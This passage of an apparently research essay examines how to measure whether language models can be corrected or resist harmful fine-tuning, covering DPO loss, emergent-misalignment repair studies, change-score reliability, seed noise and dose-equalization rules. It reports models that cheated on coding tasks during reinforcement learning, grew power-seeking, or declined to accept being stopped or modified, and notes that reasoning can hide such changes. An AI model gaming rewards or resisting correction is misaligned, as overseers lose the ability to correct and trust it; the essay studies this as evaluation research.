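Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. The reference is usually a copy of the model from just before this training. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), for example, repeats DPO in cycles and uses the model from the start of each cycle as that cycle's reference.

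If every checkpoint serves as its own reference, π and π_ref are identical before the first step. Both ratios are 1, both of their logarithms are 0, and

starting loss = −log σ(0) = −log(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Every checkpoint starts with a loss of 0.693 on every pair, whatever it already prefers. Suppose checkpoint A makes the good answer nine times as likely as the bad one, while B makes the bad answer nine times as likely as the good one. Training then multiplies the odds of the good answer over the bad one by nine in both checkpoints. With β at 0.1, both losses fall to 0.589. A now favours the good answer by 81 to 1, but B has only reached a tie. Someone who looked only at the losses could not tell A and B apart. With β at 0.4, the same change would have lowered both losses to 0.347, so a description of the dose has to include β.

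Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved how low the loss has to go. If the reference makes the bad answer eᶜ times as likely as the good one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

For checkpoint B, this threshold is 0.589. It would be 0.224 if B had favoured the bad answer by a million to one, which is possible with long answers because the probabilities of many tokens multiply. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on pairs of more and less helpful or harmless answers. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because of pairs that the model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had originally ranked wrongly.

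Giving every candidate the same outside reference would make the starting losses differ, but it would also make the training differ. DPO gives more weight to pairs on which the model favours the bad answer more than the reference does, so the weights would vary between candidates from the first step. If each checkpoint is its own reference, every pair starts with the same weight. It seems better to do this and ignore the training loss when scoring the response.

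An evaluator could instead track how much more likely a model makes good answers than bad ones on a fixed set of pairs. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a measure like this on three models they had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They warn that it doesn't directly estimate how often a model will write misaligned answers. On ten validation pairs, the three models had shifted toward the bad answers by almost the same amount, between 0.290 and 0.296. But when the models wrote answers to a different set of prompts, 34.5% of the financial model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 27% for each of the other two.

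At the end of the probe, each model should therefore write answers to new prompts, and the evaluator should compare how often the answers are aligned after the real dose and after the sham dose. The sham dose could use pairs that differ in something harmless, such as British and American spelling, with the same β, learning rate and number of steps as the real dose.

### How quickly repair works

The best-known repairs involve emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers on the main test were misaligned, which the researchers attribute to a single ambiguous answer. After the same number of steps on health advice, 0.5% were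 misaligned.

The repair was slower on a broader set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour became less common but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code, the original fault, than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that training in a different area may mainly stop the misalignment from spreading, while training in the same area does more to undo its cause.

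The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. One feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing its activity makes GPT-4o misaligned. The feature became less active during the repair with health advice but did not return to its original level.

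It is unclear how much this matters, since a leftover trace might never affect what the model does. But in other experiments, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the main test found any misalignment. A developer who stopped at 35 steps because the main score looked good could therefore miss a problem that the score doesn't detect.

Some of the apparent speed of repair may also come from the length of the answers. *An Emergent Mirage* used safe financial advice that was much longer than the risky advice, and reports that most of the rapid repair disappeared when the lengths were made similar. This result comes from one model with 14 billion weights, so it doesn't show that length explains the results for GPT-4o. Still, a corrective dose should use good and bad answers of about the same length. Otherwise, the probe might measure how readily a model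 learns to write longer answers.

### How far repair spreads

A repair can also work in one setting and fail in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well on chat tests, but it remained misaligned on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes actions. This repair would have scored high on a correctability probe that trained and tested models only in chat. *ClawSafety* (2026) proposes that safety in chat doesn't fully carry over to agents in general.

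*Conditional misalignment* describes a smaller effect of the same kind. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. On the usual questions, it almost never gave misaligned answers. It gave them about ten times as often when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure code data. The rate was still only 0.41%, mostly from two of the eight questions, so most developers would probably consider the repair a success. But the original GPT-4o never gave such answers under this prompt, and the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

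Other experiments are more encouraging. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a dataset covering three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They misaligned models on one combination at a time, such as bad medical advice, then trained them on good answers from each of the 12 combinations. They tested the resulting models on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects.

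Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task as the bad data. Repair depended much less on the task, and most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero. So a developer might be able to fix this kind of fault without knowing exactly which data caused it. But the prompts were fairly ordinary, so a fault that appears only with an unusual cue could have remained.

Such general training does not correct every fault. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on 1,000 examples in which sharing or keeping data was appropriate, such as preserving research data so that others could check the results. The models then also advised sharing or keeping app users' private data, and their rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%.

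Mixing in as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent this, but adding good answers about privacy greatly reduced it. The researchers added the safety data during the original training and didn't try to repair the models afterwards. Still, the results suggest that a model's response to a general corrective dose may be a poor guide to how well training would correct its narrower faults.

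### Comparing models

Little published work compares how quickly different models can be repaired, and even less compares checkpoints of the same model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) come close in *Safety at One Shot*. They damaged several models in various ways, including by training them on 100 harmful examples, and then gave them all the same tiny corrective dose. The dose was one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal, and the models trained on it ten times. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

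| Model | Originally | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |

Llama is the most correctable when measured by improvement, with a gain of 95.5 points, followed by Qwen with 88.8 and Mistral with 82.1. But each model ended up slightly safer than it was originally, and their safety ranking did not change. An evaluator could have predicted that ranking from the original static scores without running the probe. Three models are too few to show that static scores generally predict the ranking, and these three differ from one another much more than neighbouring checkpoints would.

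After repair with a single refusal example, the models in a related experiment by Zhang, He and colleagues kept nearly all of what they had learned from ordinary fine-tuning. Llama, which had been trained to write database queries, scored 98.3 on that task both before and after the repair, so the example had not simply taught it to refuse everything. But the researchers had chosen the example with an algorithm designed to find one that works well, and a randomly chosen one might do less.

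In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such fast repairs. They found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests that a model answered from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. A few safety examples could then restore the refusals. Even without any training, starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers.

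Guo and colleagues then compared what happened inside a model before and after the damage. The signal for refusing was still there, but a stronger signal for complying now outweighed it, and the last layers largely determined whether the model refused or complied. The repair therefore seems to restore a connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, without having to teach the model what harm is.

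In most of these experiments, researchers damaged an aligned model and then restored behaviour it had already learned, which may be the biggest limitation of the evidence on correctability. A developer who finds a new fault after release may have to teach the model something it has never done. That could be much harder, and Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO corrected so few of the model's original mistakes gives some reason to expect it. A probe that repairs planted damage would miss this difficulty.

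When fine-tuning damages a model, developers can also go back to an earlier checkpoint instead of repairing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the intended task. Correctability matters more when every checkpoint already has the fault, or when going back would lose too much useful training.

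### The conflict with resistance

A model that changes easily in response to any training is correctable but also fragile, and the same experiments often provide evidence of both. Zhang, Li and colleagues needed only 13 harmful examples to seriously damage the safety of two models, and Guo and colleagues did it with 100 harmless ones. *An Emergent Mirage* argues that corrections may fail if a model has too little plasticity, and that alignment may not last if it has too much.

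Models that resist training may also be harder to correct. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Gemma 2 resisted five of the six methods used to misalign it. The sixth, ORPO, succeeded by training the model to imitate the chosen answers while making the rejected ones less likely. When Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the model, the methods that helped were only partly effective. On the versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted misalignment, three of the six safety training methods made the model less safe. These results are a reason for caution, but they don't establish a general rule because the study tested repair on only two models.

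They also misaligned and repaired a Llama model five times in a row. Both kinds of training tended to become less effective over the rounds, so later repairs left the model less safe than earlier ones had, and later attacks left it less harmful. The model seems to have become more resistant to both, as one would expect if the property that makes a model resist harmful training also makes it harder to correct.

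A developer wants a model that improves readily with corrective training but degrades little under harmful training. Suppose one checkpoint gains 20 points from a corrective dose and loses 20 from a harmful one, while another gains 15 and loses 3. Most developers would prefer the second, even though corrective training improves it less.

A model can be selective because its existing weights can make some changes easier than others, even though the training algorithm fits whatever data it receives, good or bad. Huang and colleagues' account of rebound allows for this. In their simplified formula, a model with many ways of giving aligned answers and few ways of giving misaligned ones is pulled toward alignment over most of the range. With N₊ at 0.1 and N₋ at 0.8, for example, the pull is toward alignment until the model gives aligned answers about 89% of the time.

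The experiments provide some support. Askin and colleagues found that the type of task affected repair less than it affected misalignment. *ClawSafety* also summarizes work by Plaut (2026), who found that agents kept the effects of safety training after later training to make them more helpful, so they could apparently learn something new without becoming less safe.

However, one of the clearest apparent cases of selectivity disappeared on further testing. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a repaired model seemed to have accepted the correction and then resisted damage, since it stayed aligned when the researchers first tried to misalign it again. They succeeded once they had matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

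These results suggest that selectivity is possible for particular faults and kinds of training, but they don't show that a developer can find it by comparing checkpoints. Most of the experiments damage a model and then repair the same copy, so the result depends partly on how bad the damage was. A better test would take several checkpoints from one training run and give one copy of each a corrective dose and another a harmful dose, with similar amounts of data and answers of similar length. If some checkpoints consistently gained more from the corrective dose and lost less from the harmful one, developers would have a reason to prefer those checkpoints.

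## Can the change be measured reliably?

Comparing checkpoints by their resistance or correctability requires subtracting one score from another. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such differences are worth calculating. The usual objection is that people who score high on one measurement mostly score high on the other, so subtracting removes much of the real difference between people but keeps the errors in both scores.

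### The reliability of a difference

Let X be a model's score before the dose, or after a sham dose, and let Y be its score after the real dose. Classical test theory, the standard way of thinking about error in psychological tests, treats each score as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average the model would get over many repetitions of the whole measurement. Then

reliability = variance of the true scores / variance of the observed scores,

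where both variances describe the spread across the models in the comparison. If the errors in X and Y have nothing to do with each other, the two variances for the difference D = Y − X are

true variance of D = r_X s_X² + r_Y s_Y² − 2 r_XY s_X s_Y

observed variance of D = s_X² + s_Y² − 2 r_XY s_X s_Y.

Here s_X and s_Y are the standard deviations of the observed scores, r_X and r_Y are their reliabilities, and r_XY is the correlation between them. The last term is the same in both lines because only the true scores make X and Y vary together. The reliability of D is the first line divided by the second. If the two standard deviations are equal, they cancel:

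reliability of D = [(r_X + r_Y)/2 − r_XY] / (1 − r_XY).

Suppose that both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and that they correlate at 0.8. The difference then has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If each test has a variance of 100, 90 of it is real and 10 is error. Subtraction cancels most of the real variance, leaving 90 + 90 − 160 = 20, but the error variances add up to 10 + 10 = 20. Noise therefore makes up half of the variance in the difference, compared with a tenth of the variance in each test.

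Scores before and after the dose could easily correlate this strongly across checkpoints from one training run, because a small dose may not change the checkpoints' ranking much. At a correlation of 0.85, the reliability of the difference would be only 0.33.

### Regression to the mean

Change scores can also be biased by regression to the mean. Suppose the checkpoints from a run average 80% on an alignment test with a reliability of 0.5, which is plausible if they are similar. A checkpoint that scores 90% is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky. The best estimate of its true score is 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 85%, so it will probably lose about 5 points if the evaluator retests it without any further training. A checkpoint that scored 70% will probably gain about 5. After a dose that had no effect, the evaluator might therefore conclude that the 90% checkpoint was fragile and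 the 70% checkpoint was easy to correct.

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, warned that raw gains tend to give people with low starting scores a "spurious advantage". They thought selecting people by raw gains was hardly defensible.

A sham dose removes this bias. The response score is then the difference between two new measurements, so chance errors in the starting score can't affect it. Chance can still affect the sham result, so a checkpoint that happens to do badly after the sham dose will look more responsive than it is. An evaluator who can't run sham doses could test every checkpoint twice at the start, using one result to group the checkpoints and the other to calculate the change.

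### The argument over gain scores

Cronbach and Furby advised against gain scores for almost every purpose. When researchers assign people to treatments at random, they can compare final scores, preferably after adjusting for initial ability. To find individuals who did unusually well, they can use a residualized gain, preferably one based on everything they knew beforehand. Even then, Cronbach and Furby thought luck was very hard to rule out. They concluded that people with questions about gains "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways". Largely in line with this advice, the studies that gave every model the same training ranked models on their final level.

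David Rogosa and John Willett replied in a 1983 paper with an algebraic argument and a worked example. In Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Willett describes the paper as disputing the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. A difference score's reliability depends on how much people's true changes differ, and the usual examples assume that they differ very little. If the two tests above correlated at 0.4 instead of 0.8, their difference would have a reliability of 0.83.

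Assuming equal standard deviations also makes differences look less reliable. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that when two tests are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if their standard deviations are the same. An effective treatment often changes the spread. If Y has twice the standard deviation of X, the reliability in the original example rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Williams and Zimmerman add that errors in the two scores may be positively correlated, in which case some of the error cancels in the difference. Model evaluators can make this more likely by using the same test prompts after the real and sham doses, and perhaps by presenting the training examples in the same order.

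This makes resistance look easier to measure than one might expect. Suppose several checkpoints start with aligned rates between 97% and 99%, and a harmful dose leaves them between 60% and 95%. Nearly all the variation in the response score then comes from the second test, so the score is almost as reliable as the post-dose level. But it also ranks the checkpoints in almost the same order as that level does, so subtracting the starting score adds little. Subtraction adds most when the checkpoints start at different levels, but regression to the mean is also most troublesome then if the evaluator has no sham dose.

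Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018), in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores*, argue that critics of change scores confused how much a person changes with how much people differ in their change. This confusion accounts for part of the dispute, because a test can measure the first well and the second badly.

### When everyone changes by the same amount

Some of the best-known effects in psychology have this problem. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) had students do seven standard tasks twice, about three weeks apart. In one of these, the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow is pointing, and they are slower when the arrows beside it point the other way. The effect is their average reaction time with conflicting arrows minus their average with matching ones.

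The slowing is easy to demonstrate in a group, but in the first study its reliability was only 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 0.66 for the two reaction times used to calculate it. Its reliability was low because the students didn't differ much in how far the arrows slowed them down. The measurement wasn't especially imprecise, with a typical error of only 15 milliseconds. In another task, people saw large letters made of small ones and responded faster to the large letters. That effect was also robust, but its estimated reliability was zero.

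Experimenters call an effect reliable if it keeps turning up, while people who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it keeps putting people in the same order. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) explains why one kind of reliability doesn't guarantee the other. Noise reduces both. Real differences between people make them easier to rank but make an average effect harder to detect, because they add to the spread around the average. An experimenter who looks for the most dependable effects will therefore tend to choose effects that differ little between people.

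Some training doses could affect different models about equally. In Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests, the worst attacks did obvious damage but left undefended models of similar size almost equally harmful, so the scores would be a poor way to choose between them. A very small dose may also fail to separate models, because it may not change any of them. To rank models, an evaluator needs a dose between these extremes, at which their scores differ clearly.

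Psychologists have had some success with a similar approach. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports five experiments with redesigned tasks that encouraged people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combination of two others gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials each.

One or two extra rounds of testing can also greatly improve the measurement of an individual's change, according to Willett's summary of another of his papers. For a model, the extra rounds could be tests after doses of different sizes, which evaluators have other reasons to run.

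### The luck of the training run

Training adds a source of noise that psychologists' formulas don't separate out. Two copies of a model trained on the same data with the same settings can still end up different, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the random seed affects harmfulness after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion, training each model on each dataset separately, with 14,624 examples from Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each training run with five different seeds and tested the models after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

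Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase was less certain. The spread was widest for Llama models trained on four passes through Dolly, whose harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Two developers who each ran this experiment once on the same model could therefore have reported scores 0.09 apart.

The test itself probably caused some of that gap. Fraser and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, and when they tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its score also varied. The variation was generally greater for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a probe may have to measure behaviour after fine-tuning has made it less consistent. When they turned this randomness off, the seed still affected the results.

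Fraser and colleagues then had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and trained it on its own answers. This did much less harm than training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after the first pass, though it ended up slightly less safe than it had started. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from what is new in the data rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

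A model's own answers contain little that is new to it, so as a sham dose they may move the weights much less than the real dose does. The response score would then include the effect of learning from unfamiliar data, whatever its subject. If the real dose is bad medical advice, for instance, good medical advice is a better control than the model's own answers.

Repeating the training can be expensive. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they tried different seeds only with Alpaca. They still argue that showing one model is safer than another requires some estimate of the uncertainty, even if that means studying fewer models.

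### Measuring the noise

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks an alignment test the way one would check a laboratory scale, by weighing the same object twice, trying known weights and working out the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase.

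The first of three sets of questions, on self-interest, tested whether a model would decline resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed. The second tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Both sets had 30 questions each, in six wordings. The third had 35 harmful requests. Another model classified the answers, and Kaplan compared how often they were aligned.

To create known differences in training, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, keeping the questions, number of examples and training settings the same. The version trained only on correct answers was the reference, in effect a sham dose. This reference was necessary because even training on correct answers made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Compared with the original models, the refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points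 for Llama and by 31 for Qwen when it answered without reasoning.

To measure noise, Kaplan had each of 40 combinations of model and settings answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any observed difference is noise. On self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for the questions about being stopped or modified and in none for the harmful requests.

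In the six comparisons where Kaplan separated the sources of variation, randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96% of it and the classifier for only 2% to 16%. The rest reflected real differences between questions in how much the answers had changed. When the classifier scored 600 answers a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than making the classifier more consistent.

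Kaplan also argues that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model, because its biases will cancel if it makes the same mistakes before and after the training. This is reasonable, but the judge's mistakes could change if training changes the form of the answers, as it did when Vishnubhotla and colleagues' fine-tuned models began answering safety questions with a single letter. Kaplan found a milder problem in that the classifier labelled even answers in which the model had misunderstood the question. Leaving these out didn't affect the main findings, but three marginal results disappeared.

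The smallest detectable change is the one that the test would find 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. On self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning, 6.5 to 8 points in Qwen without it, and 8 to 11 points in Llama. On the harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points.

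These figures raise doubts about some of the research on emergent misalignment, which often deals with much smaller changes. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. The usual test collects 400 answers, which are far from independent because they come from only eight questions, and they can't show how the model would respond to a different question. This criticism applies much less to large effects, such as a third of all answers becoming misaligned.

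Combining different kinds of questions into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared Qwen before and after training on entirely harmful advice. Its overall score on seven aspects of alignment fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18. Kaplan wrote new questions about self-interest for the main experiments, and the score on those fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because Kaplan had chosen self-interest partly for its large drop in the preliminary run.

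### With and without reasoning

Turning off Qwen's reasoning produced the most surprising result. The table shows the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the version trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
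| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen could reason, training data that was 75% harmful seemed to have almost no effect. The result was precise enough to make a change of more than about 3 points unlikely. But the same weights scored 30 points lower than the reference when the model had to answer immediately. The 75% version also gave harmful advice on 2% of medical questions outside the training data with reasoning, and on 42% without it.

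A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, the drop on self-interest at the 75% dose was about 5 points, compared with 21 without reasoning in the same experiment. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence reduced the drop from 23 points to about 15, though this effect is less certain.

The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions. Its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and it rarely gave an aligned answer after reasoning to a misaligned position. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning may have mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning, because the training examples contained none. Another possibility is that reasoning lets the earlier safety training take effect again. Reasoning also raised the reference version's aligned rate, which left less room at the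 top of the scale for differences to show, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

Kaplan also measured the models' activations along directions associated with particular traits. The 75% dose moved Qwen's power-seeking reading 71% as far as the 100% dose did, which closely matches the result for its behaviour without reasoning. These readings are hard to interpret on their own, though. Training on correct advice had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's behaviour less aligned.

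The test was most precise with reasoning on, but it missed the change in that setting. Precision means only that repeating the test would give a similar answer. A training probe should therefore test reasoning models with reasoning on and off, particularly since customers may turn it off or shorten it to save money. Kaplan studied only two fairly small models, so it is unclear whether reasoning hides as much in larger ones.

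### Detecting a change and ranking models

Kaplan's method is designed to test whether one model has changed. Ranking several models by how much they changed is harder. In the table, Qwen looks much more resistant than Llama at the 75% dose when Qwen's reasoning is on, but much less resistant when it is off. Qwen also starts with a higher aligned rate than Llama, so a 10-point drop may not mean the same thing for both.

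Another reason is that Kaplan's intervals account for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, but not for variation between training runs. Kaplan repeated only three of the fine-tunes with a second seed. For Qwen with reasoning, the two results were close, at −1.2 and −2.3 points for the 75% dose and −12.1 and −12.4 for the 100% dose. For Llama at 100%, they were −30.6 and −25.3. That 5-point gap hardly weakens the evidence that harmful advice affected Llama, but it could easily change Llama's place in a ranking.

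To see how much repeated training would help, suppose the evaluator runs the whole probe n times on each model, with a different seed each time, and averages the response scores. The reliability of the averages is

reliability = T² / (T² + S²/n),

where T is the standard deviation of the models' true responses and S is the standard deviation of the results when the evaluator repeats the probe on the same model. If T is 4 points and S is 3, then

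- with one seed, reliability = 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64;
- with five seeds, reliability = 16 / (16 + 9/5) = 0.90.

If the true responses of two models differ by 4 points, a single run of each would put them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. Averaging five runs of each would reduce this to about 2%, assuming normally distributed noise.

The value of 3 for S is only illustrative, but it isn't extreme. Five results spanning 9 points, as in Fraser and colleagues' worst case, would typically come from a standard deviation of about 4. If the real and sham runs each have an independent spread of 3 points, the reliability falls to 0.47 with one pair of runs and 0.82 with five.

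More seeds won't make up for too few questions. If every run uses the same eight questions, the evaluator may get a very repeatable ranking that a different set of questions would overturn. The winner's score will also tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best-looking of many checkpoints tends to score lower on new questions.

The spread of true responses across models affects reliability even more than the number of seeds. A spread of 4 points may be realistic for models from different developers, but neighbouring checkpoints could be much more alike. If their true responses have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability is 0.10 with one seed and 0.36 with five, and reaching 0.90 would take 81 runs of the probe for each checkpoint. With a small budget, looking for large differences makes more sense, such as the 87-point drop in Bakman and colleagues' fragile Llama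 model after a single step of training.

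## Is the same training the same test for every model?

A response score can be repeatable without measuring what the evaluator thinks it measures. Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 honest answers, but one has already seen similar data. That model will probably change less, no matter how many seeds the evaluator runs, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it is hard to correct. Psychologists call this a problem of validity and have argued about it for decades in dynamic assessment.

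### The dispute over dynamic assessment

One complaint is that nobody has clearly defined what the tests measure. Psychologists have used "learning potential", "learning ability", "trainability" and "cognitive modifiability" almost interchangeably. Elliott and colleagues point out that if these are different things, researchers need different evidence to validate a test of each, and a good test of one could be a poor test of another.

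In 1992, the psychologists Frisby and Braden criticized Feuerstein's methods. According to *The dynamic assessment approach* (Tzuriel, 1992), a reply in the same journal issue, they thought that Feuerstein's tasks reflected social intelligence and that some of the mental processes he wanted to assess were matters of personality and motivation, which ordinary tests already measure. If so, a child who is eager to please the examiner might improve more than an equally able child who isn't.

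Tzuriel replied that they had judged Feuerstein by the standards of a different theory and had ignored recent research supporting the reliability and validity of dynamic assessment. The point about theory is a fair defence of a method meant to help one child. It is a much weaker defence when the method is used to compare several children, or several checkpoints, because the scores then have to mean the same thing for all of them.

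The result can also depend on who or what does the teaching. In *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, children took a learning test based on figure puzzles, either one-on-one with a trained person or on a computer. Children showed more learning potential when they took the test with a person.

Gains may also fail to transfer. Elliott and colleagues discuss programmes that train abilities such as working memory. Children often improve at the exercises, but the gains don't seem to carry over to classrooms, perhaps because they come only from practice or a strategy that works nowhere else. A review of 50 studies of such teaching for struggling children found few that showed it worked. These studies evaluated training, not dynamic tests, but they weaken the hope that a test could find a faulty mental process for a teacher to repair.

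Defenders of dynamic assessment make the good general argument that the best test of any performance is a sample of that performance. *Applications and challenges in dynamic assessment* lists this among the approach's assumptions. A school that wants to know how well a child learns from teaching should teach the child something and see what happens. Some defenders also think the confusion over terms has eased. *Dynamic assessment in educational settings* (2018) argues that psychologists can now agree fairly easily on what they are measuring, and can respect their differences if they are clear about each test's purpose.

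The purpose of the test matters a great deal for checkpoints, because choosing one is a form of selection. Elliott (2003), in an earlier article also called *Dynamic Assessment in Educational Settings*, argued that psychologists should use dynamic tests to help teachers plan lessons rather than to classify, predict or select. He called for controlled studies of whether the resulting advice helps children, but 15 years later Elliott and colleagues reported that nobody had published any. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* likewise finds more evidence that the tests predict outcomes than that using them brings benefits.

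Elliott and colleagues also describe an imaginary girl, Olivia, who does badly at school but shows a lot of untapped potential in a dynamic test. Unless her school starts to teach her differently, the test's prediction that she will improve will be wrong. A correctability score has the same limitation, because it may predict nothing if the developer never corrects the model or uses a method very different from the one in the test.

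### Four ways to equalize a dose

The argument about samples applies well to models, because a developer can fine-tune a copy to see how the model responds. But to compare several models, the evaluator has to decide what counts as giving them the same training.

The easiest rule is to use the same data, settings and number of steps for every model, which imitates a customer following a standard recipe. But a step with the same learning rate can change one model much more than another, as it did with the two tiny networks that gave the same answers before training. In networks like these, the change is roughly proportional to W₁² + W₂², which is 2 for the network with weights of 1 and 1, and 100.01 for the one with weights of 10 and 0.1.

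The evaluator could instead train each model until its answers have changed by the same amount. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

movement = Σ p_after(y) × ln[p_after(y) / p_before(y)],

where the sum covers every possible answer y to a prompt. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 80% of the time, the movement is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. The evaluator would average this over many prompts.

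Matching how far the models move corrects for differences in how far each training step takes them. But it's an odd way to measure resistance, because a model that hardly changes gets more training until it does. The result is closer to a measure of selectivity, meaning how much of a given change in a model's behaviour affects its alignment.

Training every model to the same training loss is easier, because the training log already records the loss. But a model that has seen similar data may start near the target and get almost no training. Models from different families also divide text into tokens differently, so two models with the same loss per token may not predict the text equally well.

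Finally, the evaluator could train every model until it has improved by the same amount at something useful, such as by 10 points on a medical test. This is close to what customers want, since they usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something.

These four rules can each favour a different model. Suppose four checkpoints, A to D, start with the same aligned rate, and harmless medical training lowers it steadily, by 2 points per 100 steps for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 5 for D. The table shows how many steps each checkpoint gets under each rule and how many points it loses.

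| What is equal | A | B | C | D | Most resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and steps | 100 steps, −2 | 100 steps, −3 | 100 steps, −4 | 100 steps, −5 | A |
| Movement | 300 steps, −6 | 100 steps, −3 | 100 steps, −4 | 100 steps, −5 | B |
| Training loss | 200 steps, −4 | 100 steps, −3 | 50 steps, −2 | 100 steps, −5 | C |
| Ability gained | 200 steps, −4 | 100 steps, −3 | 100 steps, −4 | 20 steps, −1 | D |

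Model A does best after 100 steps because each step changes it so little. Model C has seen similar text before, so it reaches the target loss in half the time model B needs. Model D loses alignment fastest, but it learns medicine so quickly that it needs only 20 steps.

All of these results are correct. A is the best choice for customers who will follow a fixed recipe, and D is the best for those who will stop once the model has improved enough. The evaluator should use the rule that best matches the later training. Comparing the rules needn't take much more training, because an evaluator who keeps the learning rate constant can save copies of the model during one long run and find the point where each rule would have ended it.

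### The case for matching capability

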